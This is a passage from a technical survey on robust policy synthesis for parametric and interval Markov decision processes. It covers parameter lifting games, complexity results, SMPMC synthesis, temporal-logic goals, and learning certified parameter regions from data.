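with $V=1$ at the targets. Robust value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly. In an interval MDP, the greedy rule from generalized lifting solves the inner minimisation.

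In the two-action example, this equation gives $\max(0.2,\,0.2)=0.2$, because it lets nature pick $x=0.2$ for action $a$ and $x=0.8$ for action $b$. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states. Nature then picks one value of $x$ for both actions, without seeing how the coin lands, and the robust value is 0.5. Pérez recalls that, for discounted rewards, deterministic policies are enough if nature chooses separately for each action, but the best policy may have to randomise if nature chooses once per state.

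A parameter that occurs at several states violates even the weaker condition. Treating its occurrences as independent still gives valid guarantees, but it can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a planner must choose between the three-step chain of the running example and a fallback that succeeds with probability 0.1. The chain succeeds with probability at least 0.126 at every valuation in the example box, so it is the better choice. If $p$ may take different values at $s_0$ and $s_1$, the chain's lower bound drops to 0.072, so the planner chooses the fallback.

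Independence is the right assumption if conditions change from step to step. He and Parker distinguish static uncertainty, where the transition probabilities are the same on every visit to a state and action, from time-varying uncertainty, where they may change between visits. A fixed but unknown failure rate is static and also has the same value at every state where it occurs.

### Robust policies from the lifted game

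In the game by Quatmann and colleagues for pMDPs, the parameter player moves after the controller and chooses parameter values separately for each state and action. Parameter lifting with opposing players therefore solves a rectangular robust MDP.

In the two-action example with threshold 0.5, the parameter player answers $a$ with $x=0.2$ and $b$ with $x=0.8$. The game therefore has value 0.2, too low to accept the box $[0.2,0.8]$. The largest possible probability is 0.8, too high to reject it, so the box stays undecided. Randomising doesn't help the controller in this game, because the parameter player chooses $x$ after seeing which action was drawn. After a split at $x=0.5$, action $b$ meets the threshold throughout $[0.2,0.5]$ and action $a$ does so throughout $[0.5,0.8]$, so both halves are accepted.

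Soundness depends on the order of moves. If the parameter player chose an end of the interval first, the controller would choose $b$ at $x=0.2$ and $a$ at $x=0.8$, and the game would have value 0.8, even though no policy succeeds with probability above 0.5 at $x=0.5$. Checking the ends of the interval is enough to find the worst case for a fixed policy, but not for a policy that adapts to the valuation.

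Suppose the controller has a strategy $\sigma$ that keeps the probability above $\lambda$ against every choice of the parameter player. Fixing $\sigma$ in the game gives the same MDP as lifting the pMC $\mathcal{M}^\sigma$. The minimum probability in this MDP is above $\lambda$, so this one policy keeps the probability above $\lambda$ at every valuation in the box. This is stronger than the theorem in the 2016 paper, which concludes only that the box violates "at most $\lambda$ under every policy". That means each valuation has some policy that gives a probability above $\lambda$, but the policy may differ between valuations.

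The converse is false. The coin toss is robust for the threshold 0.5 but loses the lifted game. A deterministic policy can also be robust but lose the lifted game if a parameter occurs at several states, as the choice between the chain and the fallback shows.

A map of accepting boxes in the angelic reading is thus a table of policies, one per box. To use it, an operator must know the true valuation well enough to pick a box. An operator who wrongly believes that $x$ is below 0.5 will choose $b$, and if $x$ is 0.8, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. A measurement may show only that $x$ lies in $[0.45,0.55]$, an interval that neither half of the map contains. The operator can then check that interval as a separate box, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.45 for either action. Arming and colleagues point out that earlier methods for pMDPs assume such measurements, which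 aren't always possible. The demonic reading avoids this problem because every policy is safe in an accepting box.

### When play reveals the parameter

A controller that cannot measure a parameter may still learn about it from what happens. Arming and colleagues study a model that adds one observation to the two-action example. The system first passes through state $A$ with probability $x$ or state $B$ with probability $1-x$, and the controller then chooses between $a$ and $b$. A policy that picks $a$ after $A$ and $b$ after $B$ succeeds with probability

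$$x^2+(1-x)^2=\tfrac12+2\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

This is 0.68 at $x=0.2$ and $x=0.8$, and 0.5 at $x=0.5$. Over the interval $[0.2,0.8]$, the policy therefore guarantees only 0.5, the same as a coin toss, although it does better than a coin toss at every value except $x=0.5$. If 0.2 and 0.8 are the only possible values of $x$, the guarantee rises to 0.68. The policy needs memory because the system is in the same state either way by the time of the choice.

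A second observation alone does not help, since it either confirms the first or produces a tie. With three observations and a majority vote, the probability of success at $x=0.8$ rises to about 0.74, and it approaches 0.8 as the number of observations grows.

To find such policies, Arming and colleagues put a probability distribution on finitely many parameter values and maximise the average probability of success. They turn the pMDP into a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Each state of the POMDP pairs an original state, which the controller observes, with a parameter value, which is hidden and never changes. With ten equally likely values of $x$, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the average is 0.704 after one observation, 0.732 after three and 0.762 after 13. It would be 0.778 if the controller could observe $x$.

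The computation took 0.003 seconds for one observation and 30 seconds for 13. On a robot model and the shared coin, the running time grew exponentially with the number of steps. A policy with a high average can still perform poorly at a particular valuation, so these policies are robust only in a weak sense.

Memory does not help a policy in a rectangular robust MDP. Nature may pick a new value of $x$ at every state, so the policy cannot use one outcome to predict the next. Treating a shared parameter as independent at each state therefore loosens the bounds and also removes any benefit from learning the parameter's value.

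### How hard robust planning is

Pérez studies the problem of deciding whether some policy guarantees at least a given discounted reward, where a reward $n$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^n$ for some $\gamma<1$. The uncertainty sets are convex polytopes, each described by a list of linear inequalities.

If the uncertainty is rectangular, the problem is in NP, because one can guess a deterministic policy and compute its worst case with a linear program of polynomial size. Robust policy iteration, which alternates between this evaluation and improving the policy, takes polynomial time for a fixed $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would settle the long-standing question of whether the winner of a parity game, a two-player game on a graph, can be determined in polynomial time. The problems are connected because an uncertainty set may contain every distribution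 over the successors of a state, which lets nature choose the next state as an opponent in a game does.

Pérez shows that the problem is in PSPACE if nature chooses once per state for all actions. The best policy may then be randomised, so the proof uses a formula over the reals stating that there are action probabilities such that, for all of nature's choices, the reward meets the threshold.

Finding a robust policy is NP-hard in general without any independence between states, as Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) note in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*. They therefore enlarge the uncertainty set to make it rectangular, which keeps the guarantee valid but can weaken it.

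For finitely many environments, one can also write the policy as a parameter valuation. In the two-action example, let $m$ be the probability of choosing $a$, and consider a pMDP whose first action selects the environment, $x=0.2$ or $x=0.8$. The attempt then succeeds with probability $0.2m+0.8(1-m)$ in one environment and $0.8m+0.2(1-m)$ in the other. A robust policy for the threshold 0.5 is a value of $m$ for which both probabilities are at least 0.5, and the only such value is $m=0.5$. This is feasibility under the demonic reading, so finding a randomised policy with a fixed amount of memory for finitely many environments is in ETR.

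Junges and colleagues use the same reversal of roles to model a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The parameters are the probabilities with which the player picks each move, and the opponent, Eve, makes the choices in the pMDP. A draw restarts the game, and Eve gives up after losing twice in a row. If the player always makes the same move in the first round, Eve can counter it and be certain to win. Picking each move with probability 1/3 in both rounds reduces the player's probability of ever losing a round to 0.8.

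### One policy for a finite set of environments

In November 2025, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, introduced a method, SMPMC, that searches for one deterministic policy that works in every environment of a finite set. The policy may also have to meet structural constraints, such as fitting into a small decision tree. Variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$ describe the policy, variables $y_1,\dots,y_m$ describe the environment, and the problem is to decide

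$$\exists x_1\dots x_n\ \ \forall y_1\dots y_m:\ \tau(x,y)\rightarrow\mathrm{viable}(x,y).$$

The formula $\tau$ contains the constraints. A policy is viable in an environment if its expected reward there meets the threshold. The SMT solver Z3 handles the logic, and Storm determines which combinations of policy and environment are viable.

In the paper's example, a beetle on a small grid has to reach a target corner. It must move in the same direction on all tiles of one colour, and its direction on blue tiles must differ from its direction on yellow tiles. Suppose Z3 has so far chosen north on yellow, south on red and west on blue, but nothing for green. Storm then solves an MDP in which the beetle may move in any direction on each green tile, independently of the others. If even the best policy of this MDP misses the threshold, no choice for green can succeed, so Z3 can abandon the branch.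 Like lifting, this relaxation allows separate choices at states that should share one.

Storm also looks for choices that did not contribute to the failure. Here the beetle never reaches a red tile, so the conflict involves only yellow and blue. Z3 can then exclude every policy that goes north on yellow and west on blue. This removes 16 policies at once, one for each pair of directions on red and green.

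If there are several environments, Z3 first generates a complete policy and then searches for an environment where that policy fails. In the example, the beetle may start in any of three places. The first candidate fails from the bottom right corner, and Z3 adds this failure as a new constraint. The next candidate moves east on red and blue tiles and north on green and yellow ones, and reaches the target from all three places. The search always ends with a policy or a proof that none exists, because there are finitely many combinations.

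Heck, Macák and colleagues ran 372 benchmarks with a 30-minute limit on each. SMPMC solved 262, including 75 that no other tool in the comparison solved. The table compares SMPMC with the best strategy of PAYNT, an existing synthesis tool, and with a single large SMT query. A dash means that PAYNT does not support the task.

| Task | Benchmarks | SMPMC | PAYNT | Single query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
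| Robust policy as a small decision tree | 112 | 77 | – | 24 |
| Extra constraints, one environment | 72 | 54 | 54 | 31 |
| Robust policy, no extra constraints | 82 | 43 | 43 | 7 |
| One environment, no extra constraints | 106 | 88 | 86 | 30 |

The large advantage in the first row is over a baseline the researchers wrote themselves because no existing tool handled the task. For robust policies without extra constraints, SMPMC and an extended version of PAYNT solved the same number of benchmarks, but each solved 16 that the other did not, so the two methods complement each other.

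In one benchmark, a robot has to collect four rocks on a 6×6 grid without knowing where they are. The researchers who introduced the benchmark knew that one policy works for all positions of the rocks, but their algorithm could not find such a policy. SMPMC found one that fits into a decision tree with five nodes, and proved that no smaller tree works. The robot slips to the left of its intended direction with probability 10%, and the policy uses this drift to spiral through the grid until it has visited every cell.

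SMPMC does not cover a continuous box directly, so a policy that works at $x=0.2$ and $x=0.8$ could still fail in between. Fixing the policy in the pMDP leaves a pMC, and lifting can then check the policy on the whole box. SMPMC is also restricted to deterministic policies. In the two-action example with these two environments and threshold 0.5, it would report that no policy exists, although the coin-toss policy meets the threshold.

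### Temporal-logic goals on interval MDPs

Robust planning can also handle goals beyond reaching a target, such as the linear temporal logic (LTL) goal "visit the charging station again and again, and never enter the hazard". For ordinary MDPs, the standard approach translates the LTL formula into an automaton that reads the run and tracks progress towards the goal. The planner then plans over pairs of a system state and an automaton state.

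In September 2026, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* showed that how far this approach carries over to interval MDPs depends on whether nature can remove transitions. An interval MDP is stable if every transition that can occur has a lower bound above 0. In a stable interval MDP, nature cannot change the graph, so whether a goal is certain or impossible depends only on the graph, as in an ordinary MDP. The remaining problem is to maximise the worst-case probability of reaching a part of the model where the controller can satisfy the goal with certainty.

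If the model is unstable, this reduction gives wrong answers. In one of the paper's examples, nature can respond to an action by sending the system back to the same state. Staying there forever would satisfy the goal, and the action guarantees success with probability at least 2/3. But the system may never reach a state from which success is certain, so a planner that maximises the probability of reaching such a state would choose another action, which succeeds with probability only 1/3.

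Instability also restricts the choice of automaton. Automata for LTL formulas are often nondeterministic. For example, an automaton for "eventually stay in the target forever" may have to guess when the final stay begins. The automata developed for ordinary MDPs still give the right probabilities in a stable model, but an unstable model requires a more restricted class, known as good-for-games automata, because the guesses have to work against an opponent who can react to them. Deciding whether an LTL goal has worst-case probability 0 or 1 in a general interval MDP is 2EXPTIME-complete.

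For stable models, the paper gives two algorithms. One is value iteration from below and above. Its upper bounds can stop improving before they reach the true value, as with the sender that retries forever, so the algorithm multiplies them by a factor slightly below 1 in each round. The result is a valid lower bound, and a factor close enough to 1 brings it as close to the true value as desired.

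The other algorithm fixes a choice for nature, finds the best policy against it with a linear program, and then updates nature's choice at each state and action. Earlier methods instead fixed the policy and searched for nature's best response among the corners of the uncertainty sets. A single set with 21 successors can have 3,879,876 corners, and the new linear program doesn't need to list them.

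In the experiments, both algorithms handled models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions. On a model with 1,600 states, the algorithm based on linear programs converged after about five rounds, but each of its rounds took longer, so the total times were similar. Goals that combine staying in the target with avoiding deadlocks were among the slowest to solve. All these models have rectangular uncertainty, so the results do not show how to plan for temporal goals when states share parameters.

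He and Parker extend interval models to several agents who act at the same time. If two agents have opposite aims, nature can be assumed to choose transition probabilities that favor the opponent, and verification takes about as long as with exact probabilities. Agents with separate aims are harder to handle. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing strategy alone. Even if every possible transition function has such an equilibrium, there may be no set of strategies that is an equilibrium for all of them.

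## Learning the parameter region from data

The methods so far start from a given set of valuations, usually a box. In practice, this set is often learned by observing a system with one fixed but unknown valuation. Each observation consists of a state, the action taken there, and the resulting state. Because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, the learned region contains the true valuation only with a certain confidence. Anything proved for every valuation in the region then holds for the real system with at least that confidence.

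### Interval learning

The standard approach ignores the parameters and learns an interval MDP. If an action was tried $N$ times in a state and led to a certain successor $K$ times, the estimated probability of this transition is $K/N$. A confidence interval around the estimate contains the true probability except with a chosen error probability $\gamma$. The usual choice, Hoeffding's inequality, extends the interval by

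$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

on each side. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, give the example of a possibly biased die. If a face never appears in five throws and $\gamma=0.1$, its probability lies between 0 and 0.55.

All the intervals have to be correct at once. If there are $m$ unknown probabilities and the total error probability may be at most $\delta$, each interval is allowed an error probability of $\gamma=\delta/m$. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of these error probabilities, $\delta$. The interval MDP therefore contains the real system with probability at least $1-\delta$, in which case a policy's worst-case value in the interval MDP is a lower bound on its real value.

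Dividing the error budget $\delta$ among the unknown probabilities widens their intervals only a little. With 10,000 tries and $\delta=0.001$, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.019 on each side of the estimate for a single unknown probability and 0.027 for each of 1,000. The larger problem is that every action in every state needs its own data, and halving the width of an interval takes four times as many tries. If an action was never tried in a state, its intervals there are $[0,1]$.

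Better statistical methods give tighter intervals. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is $[0,0.45]$ for the unseen face of the die. Meggendorfer and colleagues combined tighter intervals with knowledge of the model's graph, which reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

### Parameter tying

Parameter tying pools the data from all transitions that have the same expression. If a robot slips with the same unknown probability on each of 100 cells, and each cell has 100 tries, pooling gives one estimate based on 10,000 tries. Its interval is about a tenth as wide as the interval from a single cell. The error budget also covers only the distinct expressions instead of every transition. The largest Mars rover model discussed below has 9.6 million transitions but only 1,543 expressions.

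*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses tying to improve an existing policy from recorded data. With high confidence, the new policy must not be worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The algorithm departs from the old policy only for actions with enough data, for example 200 tries. Tying pools counts across actions, so they reach this number sooner. On a grid world and a rock-paper-scissors game, tying reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100.

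With tying, however, one wrong estimate affects many decisions. Engelen and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,024 times. On three models, the average performance over the worst runs fell below the old policy's performance, and it fell further with tying than without. Raising the minimum number of tries to 1,000 suppressed this effect in rock-paper-scissors. All the losses stayed within the permitted margin.

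### From intervals to valuations

Tying only works if two expressions are identical. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, published in May 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues also combine data from different expressions that share parameters. Their method has three steps:

1. Pool the data for each expression $f$ and compute a confidence interval $[l_f,u_f]$.
2. Treat the interval as a constraint on the parameters, $l_f\le f(v)\le u_f$.
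3. Keep the valuations that satisfy all the constraints:

$$\mathcal{U}=\{v\in R\mid l_f\le f(v)\le u_f\ \text{ for every expression } f\}.$$

Here $R$ is the box of all valuations considered possible beforehand. If all the intervals are correct, the true valuation satisfies every constraint, so the region $\mathcal{U}$ contains it with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For example, suppose the data give $[0.35,0.55]$ for a transition with probability $x$ and $[0.5,0.7]$ for one with probability $1-x$. The second interval means that $x$ lies in $[0.3,0.5]$, and intersecting this with the first gives $[0.35,0.5]$.

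In the three-step chain, let these be the intervals for the successful steps out of $s_0$ and $s_1$, with $x=p$, and let $q$ lie in $[0.6,0.7]$. The interval chain gives a lower bound of $0.35\cdot0.5\cdot0.6=0.105$ on the probability of reaching the goal. On the learned region, $p(1-p)$ is at least $0.35\cdot0.65=0.2275$, so the lower bound rises to $0.1365$. This is enough to prove from the same data that the probability is at least $0.12$, which the interval chain's bound is too low to show. Tying could also have combined the data from these two states, because the failing step out of $s_1$ has probability $p$.

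The rover example shows what tying cannot do. A rover communicates over two channels with unknown reliabilities $x$ and $y$, and its position determines how much each channel contributes. Suppose the data give these intervals for two positions:

$$0.60\le\tfrac34x+\tfrac14y\le0.64,\qquad 0.70\le\tfrac14x+\tfrac34y\le0.76.$$

At a third position, communication succeeds with probability $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12y$. This is the average of the other two expressions, so it must lie in $[0.65,0.70]$, even if the rover has never visited that position.

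### Relaxing the region

Planning against $\mathcal{U}$ exactly is hard because states share parameters, so Schnitzer and colleagues compare three relaxations, each of which enlarges the uncertainty set.

| Relaxation | What it keeps | What it loses | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate valuation from $\mathcal{U}$ for each state and action | All constraints within one action | Consistency between states and actions | A linear program per state and action in every round of value iteration |
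| Separate interval for each expression | The range of each expression over $\mathcal{U}$ | Also dependencies between an action's transitions | Two linear programs per expression, once |
| Enclosing box | The range of each parameter over $\mathcal{U}$ | Also dependencies between parameters | Two linear programs per parameter, once |

The first relaxation is the tightest and the enclosing box is the loosest. The second is never looser than the original tied intervals, but the enclosing box can be. In the rover example, the smallest box that contains $\mathcal{U}$ is $[0.52,0.61]\times[0.73,0.84]$. Over this box, the success probability at the first position ranges from 0.5725 to 0.6675, although the data had already narrowed it to $[0.60,0.64]$. Intersecting the new intervals with the original ones avoids this loss.

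The box-based methods of the earlier sections apply to the enclosing box. If parameter lifting proves that the box is accepting, the real system satisfies the specification with confidence at least $1-\delta$. If the box stays undecided, one can split it and discard any part that does not overlap $\mathcal{U}$.

Linear programming works here because linear expressions give $\mathcal{U}$ flat sides. For a product $xy$, the method introduces a variable $z$ and four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope. If $a$ and $b$ are the lower bounds of $x$ and $y$, then $(x-a)(y-b)\ge0$, which gives

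$$z\ge bx+ay-ab.$$

The other combinations of bounds give the remaining three inequalities. The error in $z$ is at most a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, so the algorithm first uses linear programs to narrow the ranges of the variables.

### What the region gains

Schnitzer and colleagues compared the relaxations on data from 100,000 runs with randomly chosen actions. The table shows bounds, with 99.9% confidence, on the value of the true system's optimal policy. The baseline already uses tying, so the differences come from combining different expressions. A dash means the computation took more than two hours.

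| Model and quantity | States | Tied intervals | Enclosing box | Interval per expression | Valuation per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, probability of avoiding a collision | 294,458 | 0.628–0.920 | 0.550–0.928 | 0.754–0.850 | 0.769–0.838 |
| Betting game, expected final coins | 93,825 | 17.5–263 | 56.5–65.5 | 56.5–65.5 | 56.5–65.5 |
| Customer engagement, expected cost | 19,994 | 39.1–45.4 | 24–687 | 41.3–43.8 | 41.3–43.8 |
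| Mars rover, probability of success | 1,749,083 | 0–0.877 | 0.044–0.922 | 0.599–0.635 | – |
| Two parallel betting games, expected final coins | 151,556 | 13–110 | 25.4–31.7 | – | – |

For the rover, tied intervals give no guarantee on the success probability, while the intervals computed from $\mathcal{U}$ guarantee 0.599. The total running time rises only from 2,169 to 2,306 seconds. For the aircraft, choosing a valuation for each state and action raises the guarantee slightly further, from 0.754 to 0.769, but takes five times as long.

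The enclosing box works well for the betting games but poorly for customer engagement, where it raises the upper bound on the cost from 45.4 to 687. The parameters in that model are the shares of different customer types, which must add up to one, and a box cannot express this constraint. But the box is the only relaxation that finished on the parallel betting games. That model has 185,209 expressions, so computing an interval for each requires solving over 370,000 linear programs.

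The learner can also use the current model to choose which actions to try next. In experiments that did this on smaller models, using $\mathcal{U}$ with a separate valuation for each state and action reached the same guarantee as tied intervals with as few as a tenth of the runs.

### Learning components separately

Systems with several components can have another kind of shared structure. In a network of machines, for example, the chance that one machine fails may depend only on its own state and its neighbours' states. A factored MDP represents each state as a list of component states and multiplies the components' transition probabilities. A learner can then pool data about a component across all joint states that affect it in the same way.

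Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, learn intervals for each component. Products of unknown probabilities are again difficult to handle because they are nonlinear. Multiplying the interval endpoints is fast but can allow impossible combinations. On seven models with given uncertainty, this method gave values between 8% and 36% worse than the exact ones. McCormick envelopes matched the exact values to the reported precision on all seven. For the aircraft model, they took 44 seconds, compared with 2,536 seconds for the exact method.

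Learning the aircraft model without using its components took a million runs to reach a given guarantee, while learning the components separately and using McCormick envelopes took 60,000.

### Policies for unseen environments

So far, all the data have come from one system. The drone operator in the earlier example faces a new environment, with its own valuation, every day. An operator who does not know the day's weather needs one policy that also works on future days. More data from one day reduces the uncertainty about that day, but the operator has to sample more days to learn about future ones.

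Rickard and colleagues assume that the valuations of the sampled environments are known exactly. They draw 200 valuations and look for the single policy whose worst-case success probability across them is highest. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the valuation where the current policy performs worst and adjusts the policy to do better there.

On one drone model, the resulting policy succeeds with probability at least 0.195 in all the sampled environments. With 99.999% confidence, its success probability falls below 0.195 in at most 24.5% of new environments. In tests, this happened in 7.7%. Merging the samples into an interval MDP gave a policy with a success probability of only 0.065 and no useful bound on the share of new environments where it does worse.

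The method of Badings and colleagues can use a different policy in each environment. On the same model, it gives a higher value, 0.301, with exceptions in at most 5.6% of environments. But when Rickard and colleagues computed a policy for one valuation and tested it on another, the policy fell short about 75% of the time.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, also do not assume that the sampled valuations are known. They typically use 300 environments to train a policy and another 300 to verify it. For each verification environment, they learn an interval MDP from up to a million runs and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance. The smallest bound is the certified value.

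Each interval MDP contains its environment with probability at least 99.99%. Assuming independence, this guarantees only about a 97% probability that all 300 do so, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99%. The theorem therefore allows a few of the bounds to be wrong and counts those environments as exceptions.

For a drone with 4,096 states, the certified success probability is 0.710, and the true worst case among the verification environments is 0.711. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments give a probability below 0.710. Of 1,000 fresh environments, 0.3% did. If the 300 environments were known exactly, the scenario bound would limit the exceptions to 1.5%, so having to learn them weakens the guarantee only a little here. However, the million runs in each environment are realistic for a drone only in simulation.

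The user can also certify a higher value by discarding the worst verification environments, but this weakens the bound on exceptions. Discarding ten of the 300 environments raises the bound from 2.7% to 7.5%.

### If the parametric form is wrong

Tying and the construction of $\mathcal{U}$ both assume that the parametric expressions correctly describe the real system, including which transitions share a parameter. The confidence level does not account for errors in these expressions.

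Such a mistake can make $\mathcal{U}$ empty. For example, if one interval requires $x$ to lie in $[0.35,0.45]$ and another requires $1-x$ to lie in $[0.4,0.5]$, no value of $x$ satisfies both. With a correct form, $\mathcal{U}$ is empty with probability at most $\delta$, so an empty region is evidence against the form. In that case, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend returning to the original intervals. These should be the intervals computed without pooling, because pooling relies on the same form.

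The parameter region can be non-empty even when the assumed parametric form is wrong. In the three-step chain, suppose the successful steps out of $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ have true probabilities 0.36, 0.51 and 0.6. The first two do not add up to one, so no single $p$ gives both. But all three lie in the intervals used above, $[0.35,0.55]$, $[0.5,0.7]$ and $[0.6,0.7]$, and the region is still non-empty. The certified lower bound over the region is 0.1365, which is above the true value of about 0.110. The interval chain's bound of 0.105 is still correct because it does not require the steps to share a parameter.

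Tying parameters that should be separate can hide the mistake. Suppose two machines fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, but the model gives them the same parameter. With equally many trials on each, the pooled estimate approaches 0.2. More data narrow the interval until it excludes both true values, and no conflict appears because both machines share one interval. Comparing the separate estimates before pooling them is therefore worthwhile. The experiments on learning $\mathcal{U}$ do not test this problem, because their data come from the same parametric models that the learner uses.

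The guarantee for unseen environments requires a parametric form only if the learner uses parameter tying to narrow the intervals. Like any guarantee from sampling, it requires future environments to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.
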